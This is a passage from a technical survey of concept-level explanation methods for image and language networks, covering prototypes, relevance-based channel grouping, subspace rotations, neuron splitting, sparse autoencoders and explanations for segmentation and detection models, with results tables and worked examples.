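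One prototype per class is enough to compare classes. Dreyer and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the prototypes of the first 20 ImageNet classes for VGG-16 and found that fish and birds formed separate groups. The brambling and robin prototypes had a similarity of 80 percent. Orange-brown colour was relevant in both, but a spotted grey and white texture was evidence for the brambling, and a mixture of brown, white and black patches for the robin. In a similar comparison of a hen and a rooster, the eye mattered equally for both, but red mattered more for the rooster.

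### How well the clusters work

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They measured coverage as how often PCX assigned a new image to the right one of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of terrier. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. They also measured how well the likelihood distinguished images of the eight classes from images of five others in the same family, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table gives the results for the three networks in that order, averaged over each network's layers.

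| Channel score | Coverage | Detection of other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 56 / 67 / 71 | 71 / 79 / 83 |
| Gradient times activation | 56 / 66 / 51 | 70 / 78 / 73 |
| LRP, composite | 42 / 57 / 50 | 66 / 73 / 68 |
| Maximum activation | 28 / 40 / 36 | 54 / 58 / 57 |
| Mean activation | 25 / 42 / 36 | 56 / 61 / 60 |

Relevance separated the classes much better than activation did. This may be partly because the backward pass starts from a class output, so a relevance vector contains some information about the network's decision that activations at the same layer do not. The composite did worse than the plain epsilon rule, although composites make better heatmaps. This is consistent with the composite's use of z-plus, which separates classes poorly. Gradient times activation did almost as well as the epsilon rule on the two ReLU networks, where the two methods are nearly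 the same calculation, but did worse on EfficientNet, which uses a different activation function.

Relevance is clearly better for telling strategies apart, but on another test it had only a small lead in finding the channels whose removal hurts the network most. The researchers removed channels in order of their importance to the nearest prototype and measured how far the logit fell. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule scored 12.2, maximum activation 11.9 and mean activation 11.1. Activation-based prototypes were more stable when fitted to different parts of the data (99 percent similarity, against 92 for the epsilon rule).

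The user has to choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes capture finer distinctions. A single prototype for the class "fireboat" shows a boat spraying a little water, while four prototypes separate boats with fountains from boats without them. Adding prototypes improves coverage and outlier detection but makes the prototypes less stable. The Gaussian mixture's covariance matrices also improve coverage. Coverage was 71 percent on EfficientNet, compared with 67 percent for k-means, a simpler method that uses only distances to cluster centres. On VGG-16, the gain was less than one percentage point.

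### Unusual predictions and common mistakes

Some prototypes exposed errors in ImageNet. The class "tiger cat" had a prototype for tigers, and "passenger car", meant for railway carriages, had one for buses. "Lacewing", an insect, had one for a butterfly called the leopard lacewing. Other prototypes relied on a channel for blur, because classes such as "milk can" and "Windsor tie" contain many low-resolution photographs. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, represented soldiers whose heads had been cropped out of the picture, which showed that the network had learned to recognize the helmet by the uniform. PCX is probably most useful because checking a handful of prototypes is far quicker than checking the thousand or so images in a class.

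PCX measures how unusual a prediction is, not how wrong it is. The most characteristic concept in the prototype for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. A prediction that relied on this watermark would get a high likelihood, because relying on it was normal for the class. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of unusual training images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used the cat's features as evidence for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, these images got their own, so such a prediction would have counted as ordinary. The likelihood is therefore a useful warning only after a person has looked at the prototypes and decided which are acceptable.

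Pictures that belong to none of the classes are easier to detect. Dreyer and colleagues gave their bird classifiers photographs of rooms, landscapes, textures and everyday objects, and measured how well the likelihood separated them from birds, again with 50 as chance and 100 as perfect. PCX scored 98.0 on average over three networks and four collections of images. The best established method, which uses the probability of the predicted class, scored 92.0. Energy, which uses the logits, scored 87.4, mostly because of one network, EfficientNet. Without that network, Energy would score 95.7 and PCX 98.5. For classifiers of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Energy was slightly better than PCX.

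PCX can at least help explain its failures. VGG-16 classified one blurry picture from outside ImageNet as a Windsor tie, and PCX accepted this as a normal prediction. The relevance vector helps explain the failure because its top concept was blur, as in one of the prototypes for that class.

The covariance matrices are the weakest part of the method, and Dreyer and colleagues note that they become unstable when data are scarce. For the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a full matrix has 131,328 different entries, while the bird dataset has about 30 training images per species, too few to determine the matrix without additional assumptions. A version of PCX that used plain distances to the prototypes instead of covariances still scored 97.1 on the bird classifiers, so most of the benefit there came from the relevance vectors.

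For simplicity, Dreyer and colleagues also treat every channel as a separate concept in their experiments. PCX can cluster scores in the same way for directions that combine several channels, but the researchers leave open which directions people would find easiest to interpret.

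## From single channels to directions and subspaces

Single channels are easy to mask, but training does not guarantee that each concept has its own channel. Several channels can respond to the same concept, and a channel can also respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore extended relevance scores to groups of channels, directions that combine channels, and parts of a single channel.

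### Four channels for buttons

Achtibat and colleagues looked for redundant channels by comparing activation maps. For each channel $q$ they take its set of $k$ reference examples, $\mathcal{X}_q$, and measure how closely another channel $p$ follows it on those images:

$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}_q} \frac{\mathbf{z}_q(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{z}_p(\mathbf{x})}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_q(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{z}_p(\mathbf{x}) \rVert}, \qquad \rho_{qp} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\phi)_{qp} + \cos(\phi)_{pq}\right).$$

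Here $\mathbf{z}_q(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation map of channel $q$, written as a list of numbers. The cosine is 1 if two maps have the same pattern, whatever their strength, and 0 if the channels are never active at the same position. The second formula averages the similarity on each channel's reference examples, because the two values can differ. For example, channel A might respond to all buttons and channel B only to round ones. On B's reference examples the two maps match, so the cosine is 1. If half of A's examples show square buttons, for which B is inactive, the average cosine on A's examples is 0.5, and $\rho$ is 0.75.

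In a late layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalization, this measure produced a cluster around channel 446. The cluster's reference examples showed typewriter and laptop keys, the round buttons of telephones and remote controls, dials, and roofing shingles photographed at an angle. The cluster includes the four button channels described earlier, and for three of them the sign of the relevance differed between a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop. A user might reasonably merge the whole cluster into one concept called "buttons", but this could hide such differences.

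| Channel | What the reference examples suggest | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Round buttons and dials | Mostly positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Mostly positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | None or slightly negative |

The network used the small differences between the channels to tell the two classes apart. Channel 446 mattered for neither class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the channels would have hidden these differences. If their relevance scores were 4, 3, −5 and 0, for example, the group would score 2, and buttons would seem hardly to matter. Similar activation is therefore a poor reason for merging channels.

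Relevance can also be used to group units, as in the cluster tree from *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*. The tree uses the absolute value of the correlation between two units' CRP scores, so units that consistently push the prediction in opposite directions can end up in the same cluster. The clusters are still useful. In one simulation, pairs of units detected DNA patterns that nearly always occurred together. Testing clusters located the information in almost every pair even with the smallest samples (200 sequences), while testing units one at a time needed at least 2,000.

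### Channels with several concepts

The opposite problem is a polysemantic channel, which responds to unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows that channel 1660 in a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports that other ResNet neurons respond to hairy dogs and mazes, to lipstick and boars, or to printed letters and orcas.

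One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has channels by having some concepts share channels. Sharing does little harm when the concepts rarely occur together, as with clocks and cauliflowers. But it makes relevance scores ambiguous, because the user cannot tell from a high score for channel 1660 which of its concepts the network detected.

### Rotating the activations

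If a concept is spread over several channels, it may correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of channels. The network has no neuron for such a combination, so there is nowhere to put a CRP mask. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, solve this by inserting a virtual layer. It multiplies the activations $\mathbf{a}$ by an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to a rotation, and then rotates them back:

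$$\mathbf{h} = U^\top \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{a}' = U\mathbf{h} = U U^\top \mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the new directions. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so $U U^\top$ leaves every vector unchanged. The layers above therefore receive the same activations as before, and the prediction stays the same. But CRP can now mask the intermediate values $\mathbf{h}$, one per direction. A block of columns $U_k$ defines a subspace, which lets a concept take up several directions.

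LRP runs as usual down to $\mathbf{a}'$ and then applies the proportional rule to the virtual layer. The relevance of subspace $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top \mathbf{a}) \cdot (U_k^\top \mathbf{c}), \qquad c_j = R_j / a_j.$$

Each entry of the context vector $\mathbf{c}$ describes how strongly the output responds to one channel, and is 0 if that channel is inactive. The relevance of a single direction $\mathbf{u}$ is $(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{a})(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{c})$, where the first factor is how much of the direction is present and the second is how strongly the output responds to it.

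If two channels both have an activation of 5 and the logit is $2a_1 - a_2 = 5$, their relevance scores are 10 and −5, so $\mathbf{c} = (2, -1)$. Rotating to the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ changes the activations to 4 + 3 = 7 and −3 + 4 = 1, and rotating back recovers (5, 5). The logit changes by 1 and −2 per unit of activation along the two directions, so their relevance scores are 7 × 1 = 7 and 1 × −2 = −2.

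To draw a conditional map for the first direction, CRP keeps that direction's 7 and sets the second direction's −2 to zero. Channel 1 contributed 4 of the 7 units and channel 2 contributed 3, so they receive 4 and 3. In the second direction, the channels contributed −3 and 4, which add up to 1, so the −2 splits into 6 for channel 1 and −8 for channel 2.

| Relevance that passes through | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total |
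| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First direction | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Second direction | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Both (the ordinary scores) | 10 | −5 | 5 |

Below the virtual layer the backward pass continues as before, so the maps for all directions add up to the ordinary heatmap. The proof that the totals agree takes one line:

$$\sum_k R_k = \mathbf{a}^\top \Big( \sum_k U_k U_k^\top \Big) \mathbf{c} = \mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{c} = \sum_j R_j.$$

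This holds for every rotation, including a random one, so scores that add up are no evidence that the directions mean anything. In the example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives one direction that averages the two channels and one that measures their difference. The first has a relevance of 5 and the second has none, because the channels are equally active. If channel 1 stood for round buttons and channel 2 for keyboards, this rotation would attribute the prediction to buttons in general and hide the difference in relevance between the two.

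### Finding the most relevant directions

The usual way to find directions is principal component analysis (PCA). Without centring, it looks for the direction $\mathbf{u}$ in which activations are strongest, by maximizing the average of $(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{a})^2$. Such a direction might represent a common background that hardly affects the class score. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which Chormai and colleagues introduced, maximizes average relevance instead:

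$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top \mathbf{a}) \cdot (U^\top \mathbf{c})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I.$$

The solution consists of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{c}^\top + \mathbf{c}\mathbf{a}^\top]$, which standard software can compute directly. Replacing $\mathbf{c}$ with $\mathbf{a}$ turns PRCA into PCA.

In the two-channel example, PCA would choose the 45-degree direction, which has a relevance of 5. PRCA would choose roughly (0.99, 0.16), halfway between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, with a relevance of 10.4. The total relevance is still 5, so the remaining direction has −5.4. PRCA therefore tends to gather the evidence for a class in the chosen subspace and leave the evidence against it outside. This helps show what supports a class, but the resulting map overstates the evidence for the prediction.

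PRCA needs only images of the class, without concept labels. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chormai and colleagues collected 10,000 activation vectors by taking 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. They made heatmaps from the relevance that passed through a single direction. To test a heatmap, they removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the image, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the class score as it fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for LRP heatmaps, where lower is better. The two VGG-16 networks have the same architecture but come from different sources. NFNet-F0 is a more recent design, and the ResNet-18 recognizes scenes instead of objects.

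| Relevance passes through | VGG-16, first | VGG-16, second | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA beat every other single direction on all four networks, and again on the two VGG-16s with Shapley values, a different attribution method. On the ResNet-18, the margin is well within the error bars, which reach 0.42. The comparison with the most relevant channel matters most for CRP because it suggests that one well-chosen direction can hold considerably more of the evidence for a class than one channel. PRCA beat the whole layer only on the VGG-16s with LRP, so there is limited support for the idea that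 it improves on the ordinary heatmap by removing contrary evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers imperceptibly changed photographs of Tibetan terriers so that each heatmap resembled that of an unrelated picture. Averaged over 50 photographs, the heatmap through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the falsified one, but including more directions brought the false pattern back. The experiment covered only one class.

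### Dividing a layer into subspaces

PRCA finds one subspace that supports a class, but that subspace may mix several concepts. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), from the same paper, divides the whole layer into $K$ subspaces. For each subspace $k$ and example $n$ it takes the positive part of the relevance, $R^+_{k,n} = \max(0, R_{k,n})$, and searches for the rotation that maximizes

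$$\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{S_k} \right)^2, \qquad S_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R^+_{k,n}\right)^2}.$$

The score $S_k$ is higher when a subspace has high relevance on a few examples instead of moderate relevance on many. Over two examples, relevances of 4 and 0 give a score of 2.8, while 2 and 2 give only 2. The outer average is higher when the subspaces have similar scores. Two subspaces with $S_k$ of 8 and 0 give 2, while 4 and 4 give 4. Together, the two averages favour subspaces that matter for different images and that all contribute something.

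Unlike PRCA's problem, this one has no direct solution. The software starts from a random rotation matrix and alternates between improving the objective and making the matrix orthogonal again, so different starts may give different subspaces. The user also has to choose the number and size of the subspaces.

For the class "basketball" on VGG-16, four subspaces produced separate maps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Another analysis divided a layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces using six classes of butterfly. One subspace responded to white dots and was relevant for both monarch and admiral butterflies, while another responded to an orange and black wing texture and was specific to monarchs.

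To measure how well the subspaces separate an explanation, Chormai and colleagues removed patches according to all four maps at once. This destroys the evidence faster if the maps mark different parts of the object. For the first VGG-16 with LRP, DRSA scored 2.81, where lower is better, compared with 5.97 for a single map. But random subspaces scored 4.07, partly because four maps can remove up to four times as many patches per step. Other divisions into subspaces are a fairer comparison. Groups of channels that Network Dissection had matched to the same labelled concept scored 3.36. Replacing $\mathbf{c}$ with $\mathbf{a}$ in DRSA's objective, so that it ignores the network's response, gave 3.20. DRSA also scored best in the other settings, except on NFNet-F0, where it tied with the $\mathbf{a}$ version at 1.96.

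So relevance improves the choice of subspaces, though on the first VGG-16 more than two thirds of the improvement over random subspaces did not depend on relevance. Maps also score well on the test only if they cover different parts of the image. A method that separated the colour of a flamingo from the texture of its feathers would gain little, because both are in the same part.

The subspaces together cover the entire layer, so their relevance scores add up to the layer's total relevance. But splitting a layer of 512 channels into four equal subspaces gives each one 128 dimensions, enough for many concepts, so a concept without a subspace of its own ends up in another concept's subspace.

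### Directions learned from labelled examples

A user who already knows which concept to look for, such as stripes, can learn a direction for it from labelled examples, as in TCAV. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, defines the concept activation vector as the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier trained on those examples.

TCAV measures only how sensitive the output is to this vector. The formula for a single direction multiplies that sensitivity by the amount of the direction present in the activations to get a relevance score. If the vector in the two-channel example is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\mathbf{c}$ is the gradient, the sensitivity is 1, the amount is 7 and the relevance is 7. A direction that is absent from an image gets zero relevance, however sensitive the output is to it.

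The relevance of one such direction and the relevance of the rest of the space always add up to the total, here 7 and −2. Scores for several concepts usually don't add up to the total, because the concepts' vectors are rarely at right angles. A second concept with the vector $(1, 0)$ would get a relevance of 10, so the two concepts would sum to 17 when the total is 5. Chormai and colleagues had to adapt their virtual layer for this reason when they tested directions learned from labelled concepts on the ResNet-18. Those directions scored 2.57 in the test with four maps, compared with 2.16 for DRSA. The difference is about as large as the error bars, which reach 0.40.

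A direction that separates examples well may also contain channels unrelated to the concept. Suppose stripes raise channel 1, and bright lighting raises channels 1 and 2 equally. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 to cancel the lighting. Channel 2 therefore becomes part of the vector for stripes and receives some of the relevance passed through it. The amount $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{a}$ can also be positive in an image without stripes, because the classifier's threshold may be above zero, while the relevance formula compares the amount with zero.

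The main limitation is that ten vectors in a layer of 512 channels leave at least 502 dimensions unexplained, including any that encode a concept nobody expected.

### Splitting a polysemantic channel

Another route keeps the channels and splits those that carry several concepts. PURE, the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on the fact that a neuron which responds to both dogs and mazes must get its input from different places in each case. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron $k$ most, and for each one computes how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

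$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = a_i \, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}.$$

The scores are gradient times activation, starting from the neuron rather than from a class. PURE then clusters the 100 lists of scores with k-means. Each cluster centre becomes a virtual neuron with its own reference examples. For a new image, PURE computes the same scores and assigns the image to the nearest centre.

The researchers tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, measuring how similar images were with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Clustering a neuron's images by lower-layer contributions put more similar images together and separated the clusters more clearly than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. One neuron, for example, responded to vegetation on the horizon. Its images looked unrelated when compared by activations because some also contained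 aeroplanes or boats, while the contributions included only what had fed into this neuron.

According to the CLIP distances, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of the ResNet-50 improved a lot when split, so most of them may have only one meaning. PURE also splits neurons with one meaning if the user asks for two clusters, and it does a poor job of splitting a neuron with three. CLIP's distances can also mislead. One neuron seemed to detect triangles, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears, and CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups even though they were the same concept for the network.

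PURE needs unlabelled images and does not modify the network. The virtual neurons' scores still add up to the original neuron's relevance, but only because PURE assigns all of that relevance to one of them. It therefore cannot divide the relevance between the two concepts when an image contains both a dog and a maze.

Hesse and colleagues build the split into the network. They look for a channel that is relevant to two classes but draws on different lower channels for each. They count the lower channels as different if their average contributions for the two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For clocks and cauliflowers in channel 1660, the similarity was 0.47. They replace the channel with one copy that lacks the connections specific to cauliflowers, another that lacks those specific to clocks, and a third that has only the shared connections. Adding the first two counts the shared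 part twice, so the network subtracts the third to keep its output the same.

Across all the channels split in that layer, the copy for the first concept responded to images of that concept at 114 percent of the original activation, and the copy for the second responded at −9 percent. On images of the second concept, the second copy responded at 125 percent and the first at −21 percent. The method requires class labels, so it would miss a channel that combines two concepts within the same class.

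*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. Like PURE, it clusters contributions from the layer below, but with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. It divides the incoming weights among new subunits. If one concept clearly dominates an input, its subunit gets that input's whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share it.

Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on lower units for fur, lines and brightness, and is split into a dog subunit and a maze subunit. The dog subunit gets the weight of 2 on fur, the maze subunit gets the weight of 3 on lines, and each gets 0.5 on brightness. In an image with fur 1, lines 1 and brightness 2, the subunits compute 3 and 4, which add up to the original unit's output of 7. If the unit had a relevance of 14, LRP could pass 6 to the dog subunit and 8 to the maze subunit, whereas PURE would have to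 choose one of them.

The sum is exact for every input, so the network's predictions do not change. However, DUNE so far works only on linear layers and 1-by-1 convolutions. Splitting solves polysemanticity but increases redundancy, because DUNE treats each unit separately. For example, ten units that each partly encode "dog" produce ten dog subunits.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions across a whole layer at once. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ from a very large set:

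$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The coefficients $a_i$ are the latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. There can be far more directions than channels, which suits superposition but rules out an orthogonal rotation. Training requires many activations but no labels.

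Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, apply this to the image encoder of CLIP. Their autoencoder has 30,000 latents, of which at most 64 are active for an image. The output $y$ is the cosine similarity between the image and a text such as "cabbage butterfly", and the score of a latent estimates how far $y$ would fall without it:

$$R_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

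This is gradient times activation again, but here the scores do not add up to the output, even with the constant and the error included. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and the normalization step before it also removes scale, so halving all the components leaves $y$ almost unchanged. The scores of all the components therefore add up to roughly zero, provided the bias in the normalization step is small. A latent gets a positive score if it pulls the image towards the text more than the image as a whole already does. The scores are useful for ranking latents, but they are not shares of the prediction.

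The scores rank latents well. Deleting latents in order of their scores on images from 100 ImageNet classes gave an area under the falling similarity curve of about 17, compared with more than 25 for a random order. Lower is better. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps, was nearly as good. The logit lens, which scores a latent by the similarity of its direction to the text regardless of the image, did clearly worse.

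Most of the 17,455 latents that were active often enough to assess had top examples that did not look much alike, although researchers often call such latents "monosemantic". Strongly active latents were easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.75). The autoencoder still yielded 5,363 distinct labels, against fewer than 500 for PCA. It also revealed combinations nobody had planned to look for. For example, latents for machines contributed to the label "crane" when the class meant the bird.

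Finding where a latent's relevance comes from takes a further step back to the input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) does this for a language model by passing the latents' scores through the gradients of the autoencoder's encoder and then of the layers below. This gives a score for each input token, the equivalent of a conditional map. Unlike LRP shares, gradients don't have to add up to 1, so the tokens' total score can differ from the latents' total.

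How much the directions leave out depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that 6 to 22 percent of the variance in the activations remained unexplained across six pairs of public autoencoders for small language models. The share of relevance left out could be larger or smaller, since a small part of the activations may have a large effect on the output. A careful user therefore scores the error term separately instead of dropping it.

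Bağcı and colleagues compared autoencoders with DUNE on DINOv2, a large vision model. They measured how similar each unit's top examples were, how well a one-concept description predicted the unit's activation, and how much the model kept its original behavior when they replaced its activations with the reconstruction.

| Units | Similarity of top examples | Fit of description | Accuracy (%) | Variance retained (%) |
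| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| PCA | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE's scores in the last two columns are perfect by construction. The first two columns are better evidence and suggest that units can be interpretable without reducing accuracy. However, the similarity measure uses the model's own representation of the images. When three vision-language models judged the examples instead, DUNE came second to a matrix factorization method that retained only 57 percent of the variance.

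Autoencoders cause a different difficulty when a researcher traces influence from latents in one layer to latents in the next, as in a concept composition graph. Many autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 1, and two latents in the upper layer have values of 5 and 4.9 before this selection. Removing a latent in the lower layer reduces the first value to 4.8. A gradient predicts only this small drop, but after selection the first latent falls to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 4.9.

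Li found that removing one latent changed the selection in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change. For one pair of autoencoders, the usual gradient-based graph had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Adding the predicted changes to all the values and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.121.

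However, on subject-verb agreement, the one task Li tried, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's output would change. The latents that switched on or off implied a bigger change in the activations than actually occurred in the model. Much of this switching therefore came from the autoencoder's cutoff, and a graph can describe the latents accurately while describing the network less accurately.

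## Other outputs, data types and transformers

CRP starts from an output value and propagates relevance back through the network. For an image classifier, that value is the logit of one class. A model that outlines every object in a street scene has a logit for every class at every pixel, so the user must choose what to start from. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain steps that the LRP rules described so far cannot handle.

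### Masks and boxes

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and the pixels of one class form a mask. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score for every class. Ordinary heatmaps add little for these models because they often just retrace the object the model has already outlined. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapted CRP to both. This version, L-CRP, changes only the starting relevance. It masks channels and chooses reference examples the same way CRP does.

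For a mask of class $y$, L-CRP starts with a 1 at every pixel where $y$ has the highest logit and a 0 everywhere else:

$$R_{(p,q,y)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_{(p,q,y)} \geq f_{(p,q,k)} \text{ for every class } k, \\ 0 & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_{(p,q,k)}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $(p,q)$, and the outputs for all other classes start with 0. The user can also limit the ones to part of a mask, such as the wheels of a bus.

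Starting each pixel in the mask at 1 makes the total relevance equal to the number of pixels in the mask, however confident the model is. It can also give too much influence to pixels the model is unsure about. Suppose a confident pixel has a logit of 10, from contributions of 12 and −2, and an uncertain one has a logit of 0.5, from contributions of 3 and −2.5. The proportional rule then gives scores of 1.2 and −0.2 for the confident pixel, but 6 and −5 for the uncertain one. The z-plus rule prevents this, and Dreyer and colleagues use it for most of their illustrations.

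For box $k$ and class $y$, L-CRP starts from that box's class score alone:

$$R_{(b,c)} = \begin{cases} f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } c = y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every box therefore gets its own explanation. The four numbers that set its position start with no relevance, so the explanation covers why the model labelled the object "sheep" but not why it put the edges of the box where it did. In one example, the heatmap marked a sheep's head and the middle of its body. The two most relevant channels responded to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with ears sticking out on both sides.

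Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on two segmentation models and two detectors. They switched off channels in order of importance, and on all four networks the output fell faster when channels were ranked by relevance, under every LRP rule, than when they were ranked by activation. Relevance was also concentrated in fewer channels. Depending on the rule and the network, 18 to 53 percent of the channels accounted for 80 percent of the relevance, while 44 to 68 percent accounted for 80 percent of the activation. In a layer with 512 channels, even 18 percent is more than 90 channels, too many for a person to study for one prediction.

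### Concepts in the background

Detectors and segmentation models are convenient for finding out whether a network relies on an object's surroundings, because the datasets already contain the object's outline. L-CRP measures this with a context score, the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the box or mask, averaged over $n$ detections:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance of channel } i \text{ outside the object in image } j}{\text{all positive relevance of channel } i \text{ in image } j}.$$

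If a channel's conditional map has 6 units of positive relevance inside the box and 2 outside, its score for that image is 0.25. The score depends on the class. One channel of the detector YOLOv6 responded to wavy textures, which were the feathers on birds and the water around boats.

Activation maps are a poor substitute for conditional maps when explaining a single bounding box. In a picture of several giraffes, a channel for their skin pattern was active on all of them, so most of the activation counted as background for any one giraffe. The conditional map for one giraffe's box stayed mostly on that giraffe.

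To check the context scores, the researchers replaced backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Scores from L-CRP correlated with this change at 0.55 to 0.80, and scores from activation at 0.50 to 0.71. Activation ranked the channels almost as well, but its scores were much too high, with a typical error of 0.40 compared with 0.17 for L-CRP. The L-CRP scores and the measured changes both involve relevance, so this comparison cannot establish that the detections themselves depended on the background.

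YOLOv6 used channels for dogs as evidence for a frisbee, and when the researchers edited the dog out of a photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. This reliance on dogs was usually small, since switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 percent in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

People and surfboards showed a similar link. Switching off channels for people hurt the detection of surfboards more than switching off channels for surfboards hurt the detection of people. In some images, switching off three background channels was enough to make the model miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 percent of people appeared with a surfboard.

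### Floods seen from drones

In March 2026, Heydari and colleagues applied the same approach to drone images of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley, using two models. PIDNet, which marked flooded areas, was trained on 1,321 images. On average, the overlap between its masks and the true ones was 83 percent of their combined area. A version of YOLOv6, which detected cars, was trained on only 435 images of the flood and was much less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.57 (1 would be perfect).

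PIDNet needed a new LRP rule. It processes an image in three branches, for detail, context and boundaries, and combines them in fusion modules that multiply a signal $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1. If $g$ is the input to the gate and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes it into that range, the output and its relevance are

$$y = x \cdot \sigma(g), \qquad R_x = R_y, \qquad R_g = 0.$$

The rule assigns all relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The researchers argue that the gate only modulates the signal, so its effect is already part of the relevance of $y$. The rule conserves relevance, but anything that acts only through a gate gets a score of zero, even if the prediction would change without it. This could hide much of the influence of boundary information in PIDNet, where that information guides the fusion.

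The researchers ran the deletion and insertion tests mentioned earlier on 100 validation images. Insertion starts with every channel at zero and restores the most relevant first. The epsilon rule, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM gave the best rankings on the two networks, while ranking by activation was only slightly better than a random order. For PIDNet, the tests covered only the last four convolutional layers, after the branches merge. Relevance reaches those layers before the fusion modules, so the tests cannot show whether the new rule works.

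Heydari and colleagues then grouped the relevance vectors into prototypes with PCX, which nobody had applied to segmentation or detection before. The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. The vectors came from a layer at the very start of the network, which may be why colour separates the groups so clearly. The flood model had ten prototypes, including long, narrow floods, wide flooded plains and flooded streets.

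The prototype for blurry vehicles covered 11 percent of the training examples. Its cosine similarity to the average car was −0.98, so its scores were almost the average scores with the signs reversed. The researchers conclude that these images are of poor quality and that users should distrust predictions close to this prototype. The reversal may also be partly due to the value that starts the backward pass. A detector can report a box with a negative logit if the threshold is low enough, and starting from a negative number reverses every sign.

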